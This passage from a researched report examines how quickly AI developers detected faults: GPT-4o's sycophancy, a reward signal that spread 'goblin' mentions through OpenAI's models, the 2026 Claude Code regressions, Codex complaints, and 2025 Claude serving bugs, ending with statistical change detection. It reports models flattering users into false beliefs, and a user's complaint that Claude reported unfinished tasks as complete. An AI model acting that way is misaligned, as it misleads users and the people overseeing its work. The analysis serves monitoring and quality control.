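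Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated Claude interactions for ones in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Validating what the user already thought was the most common way of distorting beliefs. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average to interactions with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values, and these interactions often included expressions of regret. Users seem to mark a conversation down when they realise that it has harmed them, and flattery makes them less likely to realise it. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would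 have rated a franker reply.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection made by Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. These gaps don't simply show that people like flattery, because in many cases the user's claim was correct and agreement was the right response.

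The gap depended heavily on who was choosing. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, meaning those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are probably closer to the Arena votes, since they also come from ordinary users. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it.

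Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used as part of the update's training. If those ratings favour flattery, training on them will increase flattery, and the increase will register as an improvement in the test. More testers wouldn't have helped, because the test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

Public complaints drew attention to the flattery when the averages had not. Averages combine the reactions of people who disliked the compliments with those of people who enjoyed them, while complaints come only from the first group. A few screenshots of absurd replies can also persuade people when statistics don't. The test may also have been too short to catch flattery that becomes irritating only after a while. OpenAI concluded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change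 over time.

The pressure from usage figures continued after the rollback. Some users found GPT-5 cold when it came out in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team that watched only usage figures would have had reason to bring some of the flattery back.

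### Goblins and gremlins, from November 2025

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 to users on 12 November 2025 and advertised one version of it as warmer than before (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025). Some users found the model oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started an investigation into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI didn't find the figures especially alarming.

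Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, which was out by mid-March 2026. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation and quoted three uses from four messages, including a warning about "legal goblins". OpenAI's staff had also noticed the increase and investigated again.

This time they found that most mentions of goblins came from one optional setting, the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told ChatGPT to be playful, enthusiastic and unpretentious. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

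The prompt never mentioned goblins, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the playful language of the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher, which OpenAI had not intended.

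### How the goblins spread

A third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy outputs. It found that mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rate under the prompt tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate elsewhere might triple from 0.02% to 0.06%. A habit that spreads this way can still look specific to one setting because it remains much rarer elsewhere.

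Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced this kind of spread in small open models. They trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. They did the same for three other habits, including sycophancy, with 15 training prompts in all. For each model they calculated

narrowness = (rate of the habit under the training prompt) − (average rate under the other prompts)

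High narrowness means that the habit stayed where the researchers had taught it. Narrowness tended to be lower when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its usual one, without a system prompt. A model taught to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under many other prompts. The correlation between narrowness and distance from the usual state was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. This could explain why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which was still a helpful assistant, though a whimsical one. Nobody has published the same measurement for OpenAI's models.

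Goblins also had a second way to spread, through the training data. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain goblins.
3. The model therefore writes about goblins more often.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's outputs as examples for later training.
5. The next round of training makes the model more comfortable still with goblins.

By the fourth step, mentions of goblins no longer depend on the original reward, because they are part of the text that a later model learns to imitate. Nothing in that text ties them to the Nerdy personality. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training can make this worse. When they taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt and then taught it the same habit under a particular prompt, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Part of that drop must come from the first round of training,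 but a model that has already picked up a habit in general use is in much the same position.

GPT-5.5 also had the habit because OpenAI had started training it before anyone found the cause. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

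OpenAI had withdrawn Nerdy in mid-March, which reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested the new model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found this instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and it attracted more attention than the goblins themselves might have. OpenAI published its explanation the following week, on 29 April 2026.

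### Was the delay due to subtlety or harmlessness?

The two cases differ most in how long OpenAI took to explain them.

| | Extreme flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins in the GPT-5 series |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April 2025 | 12 November 2025, or earlier |
| Onset to detection | About 3 days | Up to 18 days until OpenAI first measured the rise |
| Detection to cause | No more than about 2 days | About 4 months |
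| Total duration | About 5 days | At least 5½ months |

The four months run from the November count to mid-March, when OpenAI withdrew Nerdy. OpenAI may have identified the reward signal some weeks later, but it hasn't published the date. The total is a minimum because GPT-5.5 still had the habit when OpenAI explained it.

OpenAI already had a figure for the rise in November and chose not to pursue it. The subtlety of the change, which OpenAI emphasises because no evaluation failed and no training metric jumped suddenly, therefore doesn't explain the four months very well. If the same count had shown a 175% rise in a racial slur, OpenAI would surely have investigated at once, although the slur would have been no easier to see. The eventual investigation split the mentions by personality and compared reward scores. These fairly simple methods might have found the cause in November, although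 the pattern was probably weaker then.

But harmlessness can't be the whole explanation either. Mentions of goblins were no more harmful in March than in November, and OpenAI returned to the problem because they had become much more common. If one reply in a thousand had mentioned goblins before GPT-5.1, a 175% increase would have brought that to fewer than three in a thousand, and most users would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

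Even people who noticed the goblins could take them for a deliberate joke. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blogger, at first thought OpenAI had added them to imitate Tumblr humour. The blogger's own chats with ChatGPT contained goblins and gremlins from late March 2025, nearly eight months before GPT-5.1. One person's chat history is weak evidence for an onset date, but OpenAI agrees that the habit may have started before November. If it did, OpenAI went months without noticing, and that part of the delay would be due to the habit's subtlety.

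The most likely explanation is that the first count came late because the changes were subtle, and the search for a cause came late because they seemed harmless. The flattery partly supports this, since HH was potentially dangerous and OpenAI withdrew it within days. GG is an exception, because OpenAI knew it was too flattering and left it in place until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though nobody can say how many of them a less flattering model would have prevented. How quickly OpenAI acted seems to have depended on what it would lose by acting as well as on the harm. It lost little by withdrawing HH, but withdrawing GG would have meant giving up better maths and coding.

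A better test of the effect of subtlety would be a fault that is hard to recognise but that users and the developer both badly want fixed, such as a coding assistant making slightly more mistakes.

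## How long did declines in coding quality last?

In March and April 2026, three changes to Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, made it worse for 34, 15 and 4 days. Programmers need working code and the companies selling assistants need to keep their customers, so both have reason to notice such declines. But a single bad answer is little evidence of a decline, because good assistants make mistakes too. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated very similar complaints about its own assistant, Codex, and found only small faults.

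### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a programmer's command line, where it can read files, edit them and run programs for long stretches without help. Anthropic gave these dates for the changes:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Duration | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Claude seemed less intelligent |
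| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Slightly worse code |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how much Claude reasons in writing before it acts, from high to medium. The default was high when the model Opus 4.6 reached Claude Code in February. Some users found that Claude occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and the extra reasoning used up their usage allowances. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the program.

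Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find by adding a startup notice and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, 34 days after the change, Anthropic returned the default to high. It had known before the change that medium effort was slightly worse, so the delay was not really a detection lag. Anthropic took that long to accept that its users would rather wait for better code.

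Individual subscribers may have waited longer. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) describes the changelog entry for 7 April as covering business plans, API customers and three cloud platforms. The entry, as described, doesn't mention the Pro and Max plans that individuals buy. Anthropic says it had resolved everything by 20 April, so the lower default could have lasted up to 47 days for these subscribers.

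The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. At every turn, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning. A cache stores the processed conversation so that the next turn costs less, but it drops the conversation after a period of inactivity, and a user who returns later pays to process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) includes an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. If a user left a conversation of 900,000 tokens for an hour, the next message could consume a significant part of the user's allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to delete Claude's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour.

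The code should have deleted older reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Suppose Claude had worked out that a test was failing because two files stored dates differently, and had decided to change both. After editing the first file, it could still see the edit but might no longer see the reason for it. It could then repeat the whole analysis or change the second file in a way that didn't match the first.

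Anthropic believes the bug also made some people reach their usage limits sooner than expected, a symptom they could measure. Because the code kept removing text from the conversation, the cached copy no longer matched and the model had to process more of the conversation again. But on 26 March, the day the bug was introduced, an Anthropic employee also announced tighter limits for busy hours, which VentureBeat reports would affect about 7% of users. Users who ran out early that week could have attributed it to the new limits.

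Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. If that period began when Anthropic first noticed the problem, detection took at most about eight days, because the whole episode lasted 15 days. If it began on 26 March, the published dates don't separate detection from diagnosis.

The third change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. This helps with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it opens a file or runs a program) and at most 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed a longer answer. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, as soon as it found that the limit made the code worse.

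### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, but many of them had a version for trying out new features rather than the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

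Human and automated code reviewers also let the bug through. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code's conversation handling, the API and the reasoning feature, so a reviewer who read only one of those parts could easily miss it. When Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code with all the relevant repositories, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 only after fixing the bug, so showing the reviewer more code in March might not have been enough to catch it.

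Tests missed the bug because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and there is little reason to make an automated test wait that long. Anthropic called this situation a corner case, but it was normal for some users. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, had 11 such sessions open when Anthropic published its explanation, and had closed dozens more that week. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in these than in recently started sessions. One person's habits don't show how many sessions the bug affected.

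The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations. Anthropic caught the problem by adding more evaluations and removing lines from the prompt, as xAI had done with Grok's instructions. One of the added evaluations showed that the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Outside testers would have struggled to see a drop of that size. MarginLab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and flags changes that are unlikely to be due to chance. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives its thresholds as about 13.8% for 50 tasks, 4.8% for 350 and 2.3% for 1,400. These roughly match the standard margin of error for a pass rate:

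margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of tasks that Claude solves and *n* is the number of tasks. If Claude solves half of them, *n* must be about 1,070 for the margin to fall to 3 percentage points. At 50 tasks a day, that takes three weeks, but the length limit lasted four days.

More testing would help. In a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of the tracker, copied by frontpage, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would produce at least 1,500 results daily. But another commenter already found it too expensive to run a benchmark often enough.

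The length limit was probably the hardest of the three faults for users to see, yet it ended soonest, after four days. Engineers were already investigating complaints about the earlier changes when it was introduced, and they found it during that search. It might otherwise have lasted for weeks, so its short duration is little evidence of how quickly anyone would have noticed it if it had been the only fault.

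### Why the complaints looked like random variation

Different people met different faults, and the mixture kept changing.

| Period (2026) | Known changes in effect | Who was likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower effort | People who kept the default setting |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower effort and the caching bug | The same people, and anyone who returned to an idle session |
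| 7 to 10 April | Caching bug | People who returned to idle sessions |
| 10 to 16 April | None, except perhaps lower effort on individual plans | Perhaps some individual subscribers |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit | Potentially anyone using Claude Code |

Somebody who always chose high effort and finished work in one sitting would have seen nothing wrong in March, while a colleague who left sessions open overnight might have found Claude hopeless by the end of the month. If the two compared experiences, they could easily have blamed the difference on their projects or prompts.

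Some complaints also contradicted the explanation that Anthropic had already given. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 14 April that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive for two weeks. A lower default effort can't explain that. The caching bug could explain at least the earlier part of those two weeks, but a developer who expected every complaint to be about effort might have dismissed this one.

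The peak in complaints was a poor guide to when the faults were active. Some of the most widely shared posts appeared on 11 and 12 April, and Nolan's article followed two days later, all within the six days when none of the three changes was in effect for most users. People were describing problems from earlier weeks, and some may not have installed the corrected version yet.

A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone using Claude Code interactively can see a drop in quality and correct it, but that in an automated pipeline, where one program passes Claude's work to the next, nobody may notice until several tasks later.

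Anthropic started looking into reports in early March, but neither its own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. By 7 April it had accepted that the lower default was a mistake, and by 10 April it had found the caching bug. The decline as a whole took between a few days and about five weeks to detect, depending on whether detection means the first suspicion or the first accepted fault.

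### What outside users measured

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published the most detailed complaint on 2 April. Laurenzo wrote that Claude ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and reported tasks as complete when they weren't. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that Claude had generated the attached report. The report's totals match those in benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Claude wrote from logs of 234,760 tool calls:

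| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are sensible, because an assistant that edits a file without reading it is more likely to break something, and people interrupt when they see it going wrong. However, most of the fall in reading came before Anthropic lowered the effort setting. The ratio was 5.2 in the week of 9 February, 2.8 a week later and 2.5 in the week of the change. The postmortem's three faults can't explain a decline that started in mid-February.

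The workload had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The baseline is also small, because Claude had deleted benvanik's logs from January. The table's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with almost 15,000 in the third. The report's count from a script that caught Claude stopping too early or avoiding responsibility is even weaker evidence. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but benvanik added its phrases in response to incidents, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet.

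Anthropic had made another change at about the time of the reported decline. On 9 February it introduced adaptive thinking for Opus 4.6, which lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, read five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high on every request. He found that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as the version of a payment API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said adaptive thinking seemed to be allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested using a setting that turns it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another soon reported similarly poor results with it off.

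Five transcripts can't show how common the problem with adaptive thinking was, and Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention it. Still, it fits the February decline better than any of the three published causes. Opus 4.6 was new that month, so a general difference between models could also explain the decline. If adaptive thinking was the cause, the full decline began almost a month before 4 March, and the published durations leave out its first phase.

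Other figures that circulated in April were much weaker evidence. One viral post said Claude had declined by 67%. That figure probably came from benvanik's estimate that Claude's reasoning had become 67% shorter, which doesn't necessarily mean that its ability fell by the same amount. On 12 April, the account behind the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's score had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first test had used six tasks and the second 30. VentureBeat reports that on the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen by only 2.2 percentage points, which could easily be noise.

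According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said the firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. The 47% figure is hard to interpret without the number of tasks or the weight of each part. The same article cites tests by another security company, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests show almost no sign of a recent decline.

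The outside evidence as a whole supports the claim that something got worse, but not any particular estimate of how much. Laurenzo and benvanik had the best data, but even their logs don't separate the effects of Anthropic's changes from the effects of their own.

### How users judged Anthropic's response

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's explanations than about the bugs. In early April, Anthropic said that it had disclosed the lower effort setting and that users could raise it, which was true but incomplete. On 11 April, one day after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, an employee wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. When Axios asked about the complaints for its 16 April article, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting.

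Anthropic published its full account on 23 April. Several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some said the company had "gaslit" them. One developer complained that people had made users doubt the quality of their own work. Kennedy welcomed the explanation but thought a month was too long to wait for it. In LeadDev, Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief at a software consultancy, called it a constructive step but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. It came only three days after the last fix, so the long delay applied only to the earlier faults.

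Users also suspected that Anthropic had cut quality to save computing power. In the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely accused the company of silently "nerfing" (weakening) Claude Code. Anthropic denied reducing quality to cope with demand, though it told Nolan that its infrastructure was stretched. The suspicion had some basis, because all three changes were meant to make Claude process or write less text. But the caching bug made Claude process more text, which nobody would do deliberately to save money.

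Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, with a waiting period. It credited users with finding the faults, especially those who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

### Codex: many complaints and no large fault

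OpenAI had faced the same kind of uncertainty six months earlier, when complaints about Codex grew after the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither employees' own use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. OpenAI decided it didn't understand the complaints well enough to dismiss them. It announced a plan to investigate them on 24 October, 39 days after the launch, and a group of engineers then worked only on the investigation for a week.

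OpenAI's team first made complaints easier to trace. A new version of the feedback command let users mark a result as good, bad or a bug, and linked each report to the specific hardware that had produced the answer. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers had. Engineers also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, because each extra combination of flags could conceal a fault.

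The group then proposed possible causes and tested them one by one. For example, it trained models on the hardware, software version, time of day and several other factors to predict how many users would keep using Codex in a given hour. If people had been leaving whenever a particular type of machine handled their requests, the predictions would have shown it.

| What OpenAI examined | What it found |
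|---|---|
| Each type of hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
| Automatic summaries of long conversations | Quality fell as the number of summaries in a session rose |
| Edits to files | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again |
| Slow commands | The model sometimes retried them with longer and longer time limits |
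| Command-line versions from 0.40 onwards | Equal performance on several evaluations, with about 10% fewer tokens from version 0.45 |
| Web search and two months of prompt changes | No regression |
| Over 100 code changes around the API | Two extra line breaks in the model's input, with no effect on performance |

The investigation also found a bug that made Codex switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. None of these problems was large enough to explain a steady decline, and Tibo concluded that there was no single cause. Codex had several small faults, and people had changed how they used it.

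Codex's conversation summaries show how hard it can be to separate changes in Codex from changes in how people use it. When a conversation nearly fills the model's memory, Codex summarizes it, clears it and continues from the summary. Each summary can lose details, and a summary of a summary can lose more. As a growing share of sessions used this feature, more people got weaker results, even if the model and the software stayed the same. OpenAI had built the feature, but people chose to continue long conversations instead of starting new ones. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning that long conversations could make Codex less accurate.

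Customers were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups. The typical length of a session had hardly changed, but more people were using Codex and using it more often. That alone can produce a wave of complaints. If each session has a probability *p* of going badly, the chance that somebody has at least one bad session in a week of *n* sessions is

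1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, a person who uses Codex five times a week has about a 10% chance of at least one bad session that week, and a person who uses it 25 times has about a 40% chance. If people increase their use from five to 25 sessions a week, four times as many of them will have a recent failure to complain about, even though the assistant is no worse. Growth in the number of customers adds to the total.

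Users' expectations can also rise. Axios mentions the theory that people get used to abilities that once felt magical and begin to notice the flaws. In the Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, someone who runs a consumer product built on language models said that heavy users always report a decline, even when every available statistic shows none. Several times, this person announced an improvement before it went live, and users immediately praised the return of the old performance. This is only an anecdote, but those users can't have been responding to the improvement, because they didn't have it yet.

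Willison (2025) likewise observed that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, though he was reporting a case in which Claude really had become worse. In March 2026, Anthropic had good reason to suspect that the complaints it received were unfounded. Nolan cites an estimate that Claude's user growth more than doubled that month, which would have brought more complaints even if Claude Code had worked perfectly.

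OpenAI's result doesn't rule out other faults. Anthropic's evaluations had also looked normal while the caching bug was deleting Claude's reasoning, because none of them reproduced an idle session, and Codex could have had a similar fault. OpenAI's search was strongest for hardware, prompts and software versions, which it tested directly, and weaker for unusual situations that nobody thought to recreate. Switching employees to the public setup would have helped with those, but they had used it for only about a week when Tibo published the findings.

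Treating every wave of complaints as a regression would have been a serious mistake with Codex. GPT-5-Codex was the obvious suspect because complaints had grown around its launch, but withdrawing it would have taken a new model away from everyone and left the older hardware and repeated summaries in place. Waiting for internal metrics to worsen, however, would have meant missing the caching bug. Both companies started with rising complaints and normal internal results, and they could tell the two situations apart only by tracing individual bad sessions to their causes.

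## Why do rare or faint symptoms take longer to notice?

Some faults are hard to notice because they affect few outputs, and others because each affected output looks almost normal. In August and September 2025, Claude had faults of both kinds at the same time. One put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. These errors were obvious but rare, and the fault lasted eight days on Claude Sonnet 4. Statistical theory gives the minimum evidence a developer needs to detect such faults. Large services collect that much evidence quickly, so the theory explains only part of the delay.

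### Three overlapping faults in Claude, 2025

All three faults were in the serving stack. Anthropic's status page and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) between them date the faults as follows:

| Fault | In effect (2025) | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to unsuitable servers, which gave worse answers |
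| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; also Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August | Foreign characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault | 26 August to 5 September; until 12 September on Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, perhaps Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes left out the most likely next words |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens of text. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way a service divides requests among its servers, and the share began to rise. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach every customer on Amazon's cloud until 18 September, so the problem lasted 44 days.

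Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Suppose a user sends 100 requests. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the user would have a 55% chance of getting at least one bad answer, but would rarely get more than a few. If all 100 belonged to one conversation and always went to the same server, the user would have a 0.8% chance of getting 100 bad answers and a 99.2% chance of getting none. Real traffic was somewhere in between. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got bad answers repeatedly and had good reason to complain, while most other people saw nothing wrong.

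The corrupted output came from misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain a Thai greeting. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice of a fault in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, from the evening of 25 August to early on 28 August, and ended when Anthropic rolled back the serving software. The dates match those of the corruption, so Anthropic probably detected it on Opus 4.1 within two and a half days. However, the notice mentioned lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble with tools, not foreign characters. Sonnet 4 also kept the fault for another five days.

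Rarity is the most likely reason that such an obvious fault lasted so long. Anthropic could hardly have left it in place until September if every English answer had contained Thai. Only a small subset of users saw the characters, and those who did could take them for a one-off glitch and ask again. When ChatGPT produced nonsense that was about as obvious in February 2024, OpenAI posted its first notice within hours. The comparison is rough because neither company has published the share of answers affected.

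The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token. The software finds the most probable candidates before choosing each token, but some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and deleted the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

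Anthropic first saw this bug in Haiku 3.5. It withdrew the change from Opus 3 about a week later, when it realised that users' complaints about that model matched the bug. Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback and began to investigate only late in the month. It therefore took at least two weeks and at most 30 days to detect the misrouted requests. By late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some people suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude.

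Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing. Two other faults were only a few days old, and the faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. By then Anthropic had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but it didn't show a single cause.

### How many outputs does it take to meet a rare fault?

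The formula for the chance of at least one bad Codex session also applies to single outputs. If a fault affects a small share *p* of outputs, someone has to read about 3/*p* randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one.

| Share of outputs affected | Outputs to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 16% (misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour) | 18 |
| 0.8% (misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in early August) | About 370 |
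| 0.25% (upper limit for the Codex language bug, in sessions) | About 1,200 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit for misrouted requests on Google's cloud) | About 750,000 |

These figures are too optimistic for the misrouted requests, because a reader could see a slightly worse answer without recognising it as a fault. They are more realistic for the Codex bug, which had an obvious symptom.

Tibo traces that bug to constrained sampling, a technique that limits which tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The faulty version produced sequences of tokens that were unusual for the model, and Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In the example OpenAI published, an explanation of some code begins in English and ends in Korean.

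Even if the bug affected 0.25% of sessions, the upper limit, a programmer with 25 sessions a week would encounter it about once every 16 weeks, too rarely to notice a pattern. It would also have barely changed OpenAI's product metrics, because even if everyone who saw it had immediately quit Codex, only one session in 400 would have ended that way. Engineers found the bug in the code before confirming that it explained users' reports. OpenAI hasn't published when the bug began, so the detection lag is unknown.

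If a service handles a million sessions a day, a fault that affects 0.25% of them causes 2,500 bad sessions daily. No single user is likely to see more than one, but someone counting them across the whole service would notice the increase quickly. The delay therefore depends on whether anyone is counting and on how far the count must rise before it can be distinguished from chance.

### The minimum delay for an alarm

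Statisticians worked on this problem long before chatbots existed, largely for quality control in factories. Their standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which keeps a running total *S* of the evidence that something has changed. Each new observation *x* updates the total:

S ← max(0, S + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

Here f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of the observation x under the old and new behaviour. Observations that are more likely under the new behaviour increase the total, and less likely ones reduce it, though never below zero. When the total reaches a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches faults sooner but produces more false alarms.

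Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, found how short the delay can be. When false alarms are rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below

delay ≈ ln(A) / D

observations. *A* is the average number of observations between false alarms that the developer will tolerate. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, which here is the average evidence that each observation adds after the change. As Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula, an alarm requires ln(*A*) units of evidence and each observation supplies *D* of them. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey later proofs that CUSUM does as well as any method can by this standard.

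When each observation is simply good or bad, and the share of bad ones rises from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

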